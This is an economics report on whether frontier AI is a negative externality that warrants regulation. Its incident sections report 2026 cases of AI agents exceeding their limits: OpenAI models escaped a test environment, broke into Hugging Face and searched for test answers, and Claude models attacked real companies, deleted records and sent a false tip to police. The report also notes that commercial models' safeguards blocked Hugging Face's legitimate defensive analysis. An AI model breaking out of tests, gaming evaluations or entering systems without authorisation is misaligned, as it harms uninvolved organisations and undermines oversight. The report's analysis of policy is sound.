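# Why frontier AI is treated as a negative externality that calls for government intervention

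## What a negative externality is, and how frontier AI came to be called one

A negative externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in it and receive no compensation. In the textbook case, people who neither own a factory nor buy its goods breathe its smoke because they live downwind. In recent years researchers, including several employed by AI companies, have applied the idea to frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. They argue that developers collect the revenue from powerful models while outsiders bear part of the risk. Developers left alone will therefore take more risk than is good for everyone, they conclude, so government should intervene.

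Economists have argued for a century about when reasoning of this kind holds, and a small example is enough to show what divides them.

### A café and its neighbours

Suppose a café puts on live music underneath a block of flats. Each night costs the café $400 for the band and staff. This is the private cost, the cost to whoever makes the decision. The people upstairs lose sleep, and together they would pay $200 for a quiet night. The social cost is the sum, $600. Each extra night of music brings in less money than the one before, because the café's regulars can only come out so often.

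| Night of the week | Takings | Private cost | Cost to neighbours | Café's profit | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $900 | $400 | $200 | $500 | $300 |
| Second | $700 | $400 | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Third | $550 | $400 | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| Fourth | $450 | $400 | $200 | $50 | −$150 |

The café plays four nights, since a fifth would take in less than it costs. If the café counted the neighbours' lost sleep, it would stop at two, because the third and fourth nights earn it $200 and cost the neighbours $400. This is a market failure, a case in which voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than they could be. Banning music entirely would go too far, because it would lose the $400 net gain from the first two nights.

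In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic remedy, which is for the state to charge for the harm. A tax of $200 a night, equal to the external cost, makes the café internalise the harm, meaning that the café now takes it into account when deciding how many nights to have music. The third night loses $50 instead of making $150, so the café stops at two. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. Its weakness is that the government has to know the external cost to set the tax correctly. A tax of $600 would end the music altogether, and a tax of $40 would change nothing.

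Ronald Coase replied in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the state may not need the number. If the neighbours have a legal right to quiet, the café will buy two nights from them and find a third too expensive. If the café has the right to play, the neighbours will pay it to give up the fourth night (any sum between $50 and $200 leaves both sides better off) and then the third, but they will not pay the $300 that the second night is worth to the café. The café plays on two nights in both cases, and the legal right only changes who pays whom.

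Coase's result holds only when rights are clear and bargaining costs little, and Coase knew that bargaining is often expensive. Forty households would have to agree on an offer, and each would gain by letting the others pay. In such cases, Coase wanted to compare the realistic options, including doing nothing, because governments also make costly mistakes.

Both parts of the reply are relevant to frontier AI. The people a model might harm could number in the billions, most have never dealt with its developer, and none can tell in advance whether they will be harmed, so they and the developer will not reach a bargain. Tracing harm to its cause may also be hard. EPA (2017), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its economists, treats that difficulty as a source of externalities in its own right, for instance where damage builds up over long periods or appears far from where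 it began. But the failure of bargaining does not show that a regulator would do better.

### Risk as a cost, and safety as a public good

Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns harm that has not happened and may never happen, but a risk of harm is still a cost. Suppose the café keeps gas cylinders in its cellar, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that would do $2 million of damage to the flats. The expected damage is $2,000 a year. The neighbours bear that cost even in years without an explosion, because an insurer would charge them for the risk and a buyer who knew about the cylinders would offer less for a flat.

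The explosion would also cost the café $500,000, or $500 a year on average. Safer storage that removed the danger would cost $1,200 a year, which is more than the $500 it would save the café but less than the $2,500 it would save the building as a whole. So the café leaves the cylinders where they are, quite possibly for decades without incident. Twenty years without an explosion would be weak evidence that the cylinders are safe, because such a run was about 98% likely even with the danger present.

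Calculating the expected cost of a risk requires a probability and a loss. An insurer can estimate both for gas cylinders, but nobody can estimate either with much precision for the most severe harms that people fear from frontier AI. The cost is therefore hard to measure, and honest people can put it near zero or very high. Even so, exposing people to the risk harms them before any accident happens.

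Some kinds of safety are also public goods, meaning that one person can enjoy them without leaving less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. National defence is the usual example, and protection against a widespread disaster also fits the definition. If a developer spends money to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, everyone is slightly safer, including people who use a competitor's model or no model at all. The developer cannot charge them for that protection. Each of them does best by letting somebody else pay, so there is too little protection.

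Customers will pay for a lot of AI safety, so developers have good reason to provide it. A firm that buys a coding assistant, for example, will pay more for one that does not delete its files. The externality argument is about the safety that customers do not buy because most of the benefit goes to others.

### The 2023 paper on frontier regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the argument. Its introduction says that society needs guardrails to keep innovation from "imposing excessive negative externalities on society". The word "excessive" implies that some harm may be worth accepting, and that the objection is to harm beyond that level.

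The paper had twenty-four authors. Of the first six, two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and the full list also included people from Microsoft, universities and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorsed every claim and no employer endorsed any, so the paper was not the AI industry's request for regulation. Still, it is unusual for employees to help write a document proposing that government might license their employers' products.

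Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. The definition includes models that only *could* have dangerous capabilities because many of the proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. In 2023, they did not think any deployed model was yet that dangerous.

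If the definition of "frontier AI" includes danger, anyone who accepts the term has already granted part of the conclusion. The plainer definition, the most capable general-purpose models of the day and their makers, is better for testing the argument because the danger still has to be shown. At the end of 2026, it covers only a few developers. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models available to the public. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

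The paper's case for regulation rests on three practical problems. It contains no economic model, but each problem has an economic reading.

- Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had been in researchers' hands for nine months before they found that it reasoned better when told to think step by step, as Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter restatement of the case, recalled. A developer cannot weigh a cost that it does not know about, even one that would fall on itself.
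- Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Users have repeatedly found wordings that get round them. The harm then passes through a customer's hands to a third person, who never dealt with the developer.
- Capabilities spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and within a week users had posted it on public websites against its terms. Training such a model is expensive and running a copy is cheap, so many more people can misuse one than could ever build one. After a leak the developer can no longer reduce the risk, whatever incentives it has.

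Only the second and third of these describe harm to outsiders. The first describes a failure of information, and the remedy for that is testing and disclosure, whether or not the harm falls on outsiders.

The paper said that self-regulation through voluntary standards and certificates would help set a baseline and prepare for formal rules, but would probably not be enough. Anderljung and Korinek were blunter about why. They argued that as models get more expensive to produce, developers have strong incentives to release them widely, even without adequate safeguards, to recover what they have spent.

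The 2023 paper also described risks in its own proposal, and did not treat the "externality" label as enough to justify regulation. Rules written too early might lock in poor ideas, or burden the reliability and safety research they were meant to encourage. A regulator without expertise might come to depend on the companies it oversees, and regulation might strengthen the largest firms. The paper supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

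Governments quickly took up the concern, though not the economic argument behind it. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. That November, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the rule lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By 2026 AI developers were themselves asking for regulation, and this report later considers how much weight their requests deserve as evidence.

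### The argument in steps

Spelled out in full, the case for intervention has six premises.

1. Building and releasing frontier AI puts risks on people who neither build it nor buy it, and who receive nothing for bearing them.
2. Developers give those risks too little weight, so they spend less on safety, or move faster, than would be best for everyone.
3. The neglected harm is large enough to matter, after allowing for the benefits that frontier AI also brings to people who have not paid for it.
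4. Private remedies, such as lawsuits, insurance and the fear of a bad name, do not close the gap.
5. Some form of government action would reduce the risk by more than enough to justify its cost.
6. The action that governments would take in practice, with ordinary errors and ordinary lobbying, would still beat leaving things alone.

Therefore, government should intervene.

Calling frontier AI a negative externality asserts the first premise and strongly suggests the second. The other premises don't follow, though people on both sides often argue as if they did. If developers neglect risks to outsiders but the courts could make developers pay for the harm, the sensible reform is to the law of damages, and a new agency would be a waste. If every premise except the last holds, there is a real market failure but no better arrangement available, which is the situation Coase warned about.

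The premises also differ in how they can be assessed. The first two are about incentives, and ordinary economic reasoning helps a lot in assessing them. The third requires numbers that hardly anyone has. The last requires a judgement about particular governments, and a reader in Washington may reasonably reach a different answer from one in Brussels.

### The official test for a new rule

US federal agencies already have a procedure for arguments of this shape. It comes from the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which President Clinton signed. An agency may regulate where a statute requires it or needs interpreting. Otherwise there must be a compelling public need, and the order's own example is a material failure of private markets to protect people's health, safety or environment. The agency should then:

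- identify the problem, including any market failure behind it, and assess how serious it is
- check whether existing rules or laws helped to cause the problem, and whether changing them would be enough
- consider alternatives to direct regulation, such as fees, tradable permits or better public information, along with the option of not regulating
- choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, unless a statute requires another, and go ahead only if the benefits justify the costs, counting those that resist measurement.

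The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees this process for the president, explains how to do the analysis in a manual called Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 2003. It lists externalities, market power and poor information as the main kinds of market failure, and says analysts should explain why the courts or the states could not deal with the problem instead. When analysts cannot quantify the benefits, it recommends a break-even analysis, which means working out how large the benefits would have to be to equal the rule's costs. This may be the only honest calculation available for a risk as uncertain as a catastrophe from AI.

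According to Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, administrations of both parties used the 2003 text for 21 years, until a revision under President Biden made it easier for new rules to pass. An order of January 31, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text.

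Two of the differences matter for AI. One is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a section-by-section study of the revision, gives the new default rate as 2%, whereas agencies following the 2003 text report results at both 3% and 7%. A $1 billion harm fifty years from now is counted today as about $370 million at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. The other difference is geographic scope. The revision kept a recommendation to take a global view of costs and benefits, while agencies following the 2003 text focus on US residents and report effects abroad separately. An agency using the 2003 text to assess a worldwide AI risk would therefore leave most of the people exposed to it out of its main total.

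The 2025 order also requires an agency that proposes a new rule to name ten existing rules for repeal and to offset the new rule's costs with savings elsewhere. The offset requirement considers only costs, so it would apply even to a rule whose benefits were a hundred times its costs. National security rules are exempt, and some AI rules might qualify. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025), writing as acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, limited the exemption to rules whose benefit-cost analysis shows better security as the main direct benefit, and attached further conditions. Clark also told agencies that the 1993 order still governs both new rules and repeals, and counted independent regulatory agencies among those covered.

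Practice has been looser than that. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) complain in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. OMB still reviews rules, however, and its *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule on fees for foreign students' work training that it received on August 20, 2026.

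Congress and the state legislatures can pass an AI law without any such analysis. The test is still useful for judging the argument, because the order of its questions makes it hard to skip from a worry to a remedy. The following sections keep to that order, beginning with the market failure, meaning which harms fall on outsiders and how much safety developers would pay for unprompted. They then cover the size of the harm, the private remedies, the choice among forms of intervention, and the ways in which intervention goes wrong. The developers' own requests for regulation come after that, because a reader who has worked through the argument is better placed to judge the people making it.

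## Deciding which AI harms fall on outsiders

AI harms range from wrong tax advice to human extinction, and only some of them are negative externalities. An analyst can sort them with four questions.

1. Who bears the harm? A loss that falls on the developer, or on a customer who chose the product, is not external.
2. Did they agree to it? Agreement counts only if people had a rough idea of the risk and could have refused.
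3. Are they compensated? The money has to come from whoever caused the harm. If the victim's own insurer pays, the victim recovers the loss but the developer still has no reason to take more care.
4. Does the harm work only through prices? A shop that loses customers to a cheaper rival suffers a real loss, but the customers gain. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and treat it separately from smoke or noise.

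A harm supports the case for intervention most directly when outsiders bear it without agreement or compensation, and when it does more than move prices. Six harms that often appear together in debates about AI differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| Harm | Who bears it | Did they agree? | Are they compensated? | Only through prices? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answer to a paying user | The user | Yes, if they know that models make mistakes | Partly, by refunds or a lower price | No | Mostly internal |
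| Break-in at an uninvolved company | The company and its customers | No | Not reliably | No | External |
| Help to someone making a biological weapon | Anyone the weapon reaches | No | No | No | External |
| Job losses | Workers whom AI replaces | No | Partly, by taxpayers | Mostly | Mostly pecuniary |
| Higher electricity prices near data centres | Other local customers | No | Rarely | Mostly | Mostly pecuniary |
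| Loss of control over AI systems | Everyone, developers included | Developers did, others did not | No | No | External, apart from the developers' own share |

Whether a harm falls on an outsider sometimes depends on the details. If a law firm relies on a model's faulty answer and loses a case, the harm falls on a client who never dealt with the developer. A user who cannot find out how often a model errs has hardly agreed to the risk either, but the problem there is poor information, and publishing error rates would help more than a tax.

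A biological attack that uses AI needs an attacker as well as a model, so only the harm the model adds should count against its developer. If the attacker could have done as well with textbooks and a search engine, the model has added nothing. Anthropic could once offer some assurance of this kind about its models and dangerous biological research. For today's models "the evidence is no longer certain", according to a company report that WDBO, a Florida radio station, quoted. Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and some of the burden falls on honest biologists.

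### The break-ins of 2026

The argument about frontier AI in 2023 was based on what models might do in the future, but in 2026 models from two leading developers broke into the systems of companies that had no part in testing them.

The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and searched for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

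Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and report the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens, a small task for each of them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead.

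OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it had seen no evidence of broader damage to those services. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as a second company that the agents entered. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident did not affect its customer data or the products its customers were paying for. The direct damage fell outside the company's business, as the definition of an externality requires.

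OpenAI bore some of the cost itself. It spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts valued this time at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to less restricted models for its defence, but Hugging Face did its own repairs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither in late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million was a bargaining position, so it is a poor measure of the damage.

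The same article reports that Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed people at OpenAI for setting up the test badly. The cause matters for preventing another break-in, but Hugging Face bore the harm on either account.

The language of externalities has since appeared in a lawsuit. On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the Hugging Face hack, and it wants a court order against further break-ins. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

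### The Claude incidents and the Philadelphia tip

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been incorrectly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

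The harm varied from one incident to another. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of an exercise, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. A later Anthropic report, published on September 9, adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Harmful code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model entered one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The September report also disclosed a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

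Anthropic said in July that it was working to put things right with the organisations it had managed to reach. Its July report does not mention compensation.

Anthropic's account of the cause changed between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' conduct matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, but the victims depended on the developer to find out what had happened and why, and its first search had missed a case.

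A set of milder incidents followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered cases on real websites, including some run by government agencies, in which Claude had submitted forms it should not have or worked around restrictions. The company judged the real-world effects minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached police, who later found it in the site's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was therefore close to nil, apart from the time police spent looking into it. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them at an innocent person.

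Disclosure was slow in most of these cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| First three Claude break-ins | April at the earliest | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | By September 9 | September 9 |
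| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | October 7 | October 9 |

People cannot bargain over a harm, or claim for it, if they do not know it happened, which is one argument for a duty to report incidents. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself and announced the break-in three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious, but it did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI got in touch. The Philadelphia police did not hear of the tip for 81 days. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report by the time it was published, and neither had noticed anything.

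These cases show that frontier AI can harm outsiders, but they give little indication of how large the harm might become. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, accepts that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The known cases are also only those that somebody found and disclosed.

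All the break-ins, however, happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which developers run partly to protect the public. Claude Mythos 5 similarly took unauthorised actions online during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The Institute found that no harm resulted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A rule that simply made such tests expensive could leave outsiders worse off, because developers would then know less about what they were releasing.

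### Why job losses need a different argument

A translator charges $500 to translate a manual. An AI service, which charges just enough to cover its costs, offers to do it equally well for $100. The client switches and saves $400. The translator fills the time with other work that pays $350, losing $150. Together they are $250 better off. The client could pay the translator the full $150 and still come out ahead, but doesn't have to.

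The translator's loss is a pecuniary externality. It is real, and she did not agree to it, but somebody else gains from it, whereas nobody gains from the coughing that factory smoke causes. A tax would have to exceed $400 to keep the translator in the job, and it would cost the client $400 to spare her a $150 loss.

The result depends on whether she finds other work. If she finds none, and the free time is worth nothing to her, she loses $500 and the two together are $100 worse off. In a flexible market she would rather cut her price below $100 than sit idle, so this net loss would occur only if something, such as a fixed pay scale, prevented her from doing so. Long unemployment can also damage people's health and families, and taxpayers pay for benefits. These effects go beyond ordinary price changes, so job loss is mostly but not entirely pecuniary.

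Fairness and insurance are better reasons to help displaced workers. People who gain from AI could compensate those who lose by it, and government can make them do so through taxes, unemployment benefits and retraining. This argument holds however careful developers are. It also does little to justify safety rules, because they would not stop a safe and reliable model from doing a translator's job.

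Many economists nonetheless worry about jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham and Anton Korinek organised it. Korinek has also written in favour of regulating frontier AI and is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the statement.

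The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and benefits such as higher living standards. It therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

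All of this depends on speed, scale and how little anyone knows, not on calling job loss an externality. Speed matters for the translator because her fallback job at $350 may disappear if AI reaches many occupations at once. Korinek similarly said when the statement came out that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them only a few years.

Steering AI towards complementing people needs a separate justification from compensation, because it assumes that developers, left alone, would build too much AI that replaces workers and too little that helps them. One possible reason they would is that, where the law taxes wages more heavily than machines, replacing a worker saves an employer more than it saves society.

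The size of the effect on jobs is also in dispute. Brynjolfsson's dashboard, built with the payroll firm ADP, covers 4.6 million workers. It shows employment among people aged 22 to 25 shrinking by more than 4% a year in occupations exposed to AI, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. But Lichtenberg also reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warns that five common measures of exposure give different results. The measures differ most for the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

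Electricity is a similar case. When a data centre starts buying power, the local price may rise, so households pay more and the owners of power stations earn more. This hurts households, but most of their loss is a transfer to the owners. Pollution from the extra generation is an ordinary externality. The cost of new power lines is in effect one too if a utility builds them for the data centre and spreads the bill over all its customers. A regulator can correct that by charging the data centre. An aluminium smelter would raise the same problems, and the remedies depend little on how capable an AI model is.

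### Whether developers' own exposure is enough

If people lost control of AI systems and everyone died, the developers would die too. Some critics of the externality argument conclude that a rational and well-informed developer already has every reason to avoid such a disaster. They see the problem as ignorance about where AI is heading, and the remedy as research.

The objection has some merit, but it applies only to disasters that reach nearly everyone. If an attack killed 10,000 of the world's about 8 billion people at random, a given founder's chance of dying would be one in 800,000, and it would not take much profit to outweigh that risk.

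Even when everyone faces the same risk of death, people do not all stand to gain the same amount. Consider a founder who would gain wealth, influence and a place in history from building a powerful system, and who values all this at a tenth of their life. In other words, they would give up a tenth of their remaining years for it. The founder comes out ahead as long as the risk of death is below 10%. A bystander who gets cheaper services and somewhat better medicine, worth a hundredth of their life, comes out ahead only below 1%. (If the gains arrive only for survivors, the limits fall slightly, to about 9.1% and 0.99%.)

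| Risk of death for everyone | Founder's net gain, as a share of a life | Bystander's net gain, as a share of a life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +9.5% | +0.5% |
| 5% | +5% | −4% |
| 20% | −10% | −19% |

At a risk of 0.5%, the founder and the bystander would both go ahead, and at 20% both would stop. Between 1% and 10%, a rational founder who is fully aware of the danger would take a risk that the bystander would refuse. At 5%, the losses of two bystanders outweigh the founder's gain, and there are billions of bystanders. Sharing the risk gives the founder their only personal reason to stop at 20%, but it isn't enough to stop them between 1% and 10%.

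This result depends on the founder having more to gain than a bystander, which may not be true. An extra billion dollars may add little to a very rich person's life. A bystander with forty years to live might expect medicine developed with AI to add another ten. That person would accept up to a 20% risk of immediate death, because an 80% chance of living fifty years is worth forty years on average. The founder would then be the more cautious of the two.

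The reversal is most extreme for someone who is seriously ill. Suppose a patient has two years to live, and rapid progress in AI would bring a one-in-four chance of a cure that lets them live forty years instead. Their life expectancy would rise to 11.5 years, so the patient gains unless the risk of immediate catastrophe exceeds about 83%. A founder who stops at a 10% risk is far too careful for this patient, whom the delay harms and who has no say in it.

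Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived an early-stage cancer. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow the pace at which models improve, because he thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger. A one-year delay would postpone the benefits by a year for a healthy 30-year-old, but for a seriously ill patient it may use up half the time in which a cure could help. Delay would therefore also harm some people, even if the average person gains from it.

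Averages also leave out consent. Some bystanders would accept a 1% risk in return for better medicine and others would refuse, but neither group has been asked.

Competition further weakens the developers' own restraint. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reported that the signers say no company can risk slowing down alone. These employees share the danger and say openly that it worries them, but a company that stops alone gives up all of its gain and removes only its own part of the danger, while its competitors carry on.

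## Working out how much safety a developer will pay for

A developer that would suffer from an accident will pay for some safety even if no law requires it. The externality argument depends on this amount being too little. How far it falls short depends on what an accident would cost the developer, what it would cost everyone else, and how much each extra dollar spent on safety reduces the risk. Nobody knows these figures for frontier AI, so the example below uses invented ones to show how they interact. It starts with a single developer because competition between developers adds a separate problem.

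### A single developer

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if its developer spends nothing on safety, and each $1 billion of safety spending cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. The risk is then 10% × e^(−s), where s is safety spending in billions of dollars and e is about 2.718. An accident would cost the developer $50 billion and other people $950 billion.

| Safety spending | Accident risk | Developer's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Developer's loss plus spending | Everyone's loss plus spending |
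|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $5.0bn | $100bn | $5.0bn | $100bn |
| $1.0bn | 3.7% | $1.8bn | $36.8bn | $2.8bn | $37.8bn |
| $1.6bn | 2.0% | $1.0bn | $20.0bn | **$2.6bn** | $21.6bn |
| $3.0bn | 0.5% | $0.2bn | $5.0bn | $3.2bn | $8.0bn |
| $4.6bn | 0.1% | $0.05bn | $1.0bn | $4.7bn | **$5.6bn** |
| $6.0bn | 0.02% | $0.01bn | $0.2bn | $6.0bn | $6.2bn |

The developer stops spending on safety when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. If it spends s billion dollars, its expected loss is 5e^(−s) billion dollars, and one more dollar of spending reduces that loss by 5e^(−s) dollars. This reduction equals one dollar when s is ln 5, so the developer stops at about $1.6 billion. The expected loss for everyone together is 100e^(−s) billion dollars, which puts the stopping point at ln 100, or about $4.6 billion.

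Raising safety spending from $1.6 billion to $4.6 billion would reduce the expected loss by $19 billion. The developer would get only $0.95 billion of that saving, so it doesn't spend the extra $3 billion.

This developer removes four-fifths of the risk without being required to, and real developers also pay a good deal for safety. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A large safety budget is therefore compatible with the externality argument. Safety spending can also go too far. In the bottom row of the table, the last $1.4 billion prevents less than $1 billion of harm.

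### What the gap depends on

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption changed | Developer spends | Risk it leaves | Best spending for everyone | Risk that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6bn | 2% | $4.6bn | 0.1% |
| Developer bears $500bn of the same total loss | $3.9bn | 0.2% | $4.6bn | 0.1% |
| Others lose $50bn instead of $950bn | $1.6bn | 2% | $2.3bn | 1% |
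| Risk starts at 1% | $0 | 1% | $2.3bn | 0.1% |
| Safety costs ten times as much | $0 | 10% | $23bn | 1% |
| Safety costs a tenth as much | $0.4bn | 0.2% | $0.7bn | 0.01% |

The developer's share of the loss matters most. As long as the developer spends anything on safety, the risk it leaves exceeds the best level by the ratio of the total loss to its own loss. That ratio is twenty in the original example, and it would be two if the developer bore half the loss. The $50 billion may be too low for a leading company today, and a company with more to lose has more reason to be careful. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's stock market flotation in November alone raised $81 billion.

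A developer that began at a 5% risk instead of 10% would spend less on safety, but it would still stop at 2%, because at that point another dollar of safety spending is worth the same to it wherever it started. It would spend nothing only if the starting risk were below 2%.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows the risk. Suppose the true starting risk is 10% but the developer believes it is 1%. It then spends nothing on safety, so the risk stays at 10% and the expected loss to everyone is $100 billion. A selfish developer that knew the true risk would leave an expected loss of $20 billion, so ignorance does more damage than selfishness in this case.

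The example leaves out the model's benefits and assumes that money can buy safety. Some safety problems may need time more than money, and a developer with rivals loses business while it takes that time.

### Adding a rival

Suppose two labs, A and B, compete for $60 billion of profit. If they move at the same speed, each gets $30 billion. If only one hurries, it gets $45 billion and the other gets $15 billion. Each lab that hurries adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident, while a careful lab adds none. An accident costs the public $900 billion. It also costs each lab $50 billion, whichever lab caused it, because customers and lawmakers turn against the whole industry.

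| Expected result, in billions of dollars | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A +30, B +30, public 0 | A +10, B +40, public −90 |
| **A hurries** | A +40, B +10, public −90 | A +20, B +20, public −180 |

If B is careful, A can earn $40 billion by hurrying or $30 billion by being careful. If B hurries, A can earn $20 billion by hurrying or $10 billion by being careful. A earns more by hurrying in both cases, and so does B, so both hurry and earn $20 billion each, although they would earn $30 billion each if both were careful. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which all parties end up worse off when each does what is best for itself. The two-player version is called the prisoner's dilemma.

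The table contains two kinds of externality. When A hurries and B does not, the public bears an expected $90 billion of harm. B also loses $20 billion, of which $5 billion is its share of the accident risk and $15 billion is business that moves to A. The lost business is only a pecuniary externality, but it is the reason A hurries. Without the extra $15 billion, A would lose $5 billion by hurrying.

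An agreement between the labs would help the public a great deal here, but only because the table has just two speeds and the careful one is perfectly safe. It would help less under the earlier formula, where labs choose how much to spend on safety. Acting alone, each lab would count only its own $50 billion and leave a 2% risk. Under an agreement to serve their joint interest, the labs would count $100 billion and reduce the risk from each to 1%, but the best level for everyone would still be 0.1%. Cooperation between labs addresses the harm they do to each other, and it protects the public only as far as the public's interests overlap with theirs.

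The dilemma also depends on how much the labs would lose in an accident. If each would lose more than $150 billion, the extra ten percentage points of risk would outweigh the $15 billion of extra business, and each would be careful whatever the other did.

### The origins of the race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how much safety developers choose. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

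A success is worth one to the winner, and a disaster is worth zero to everyone. The paper uses "enmity" to mean how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of zero, a losing team values the winner's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of one, it values that success no more than a disaster.

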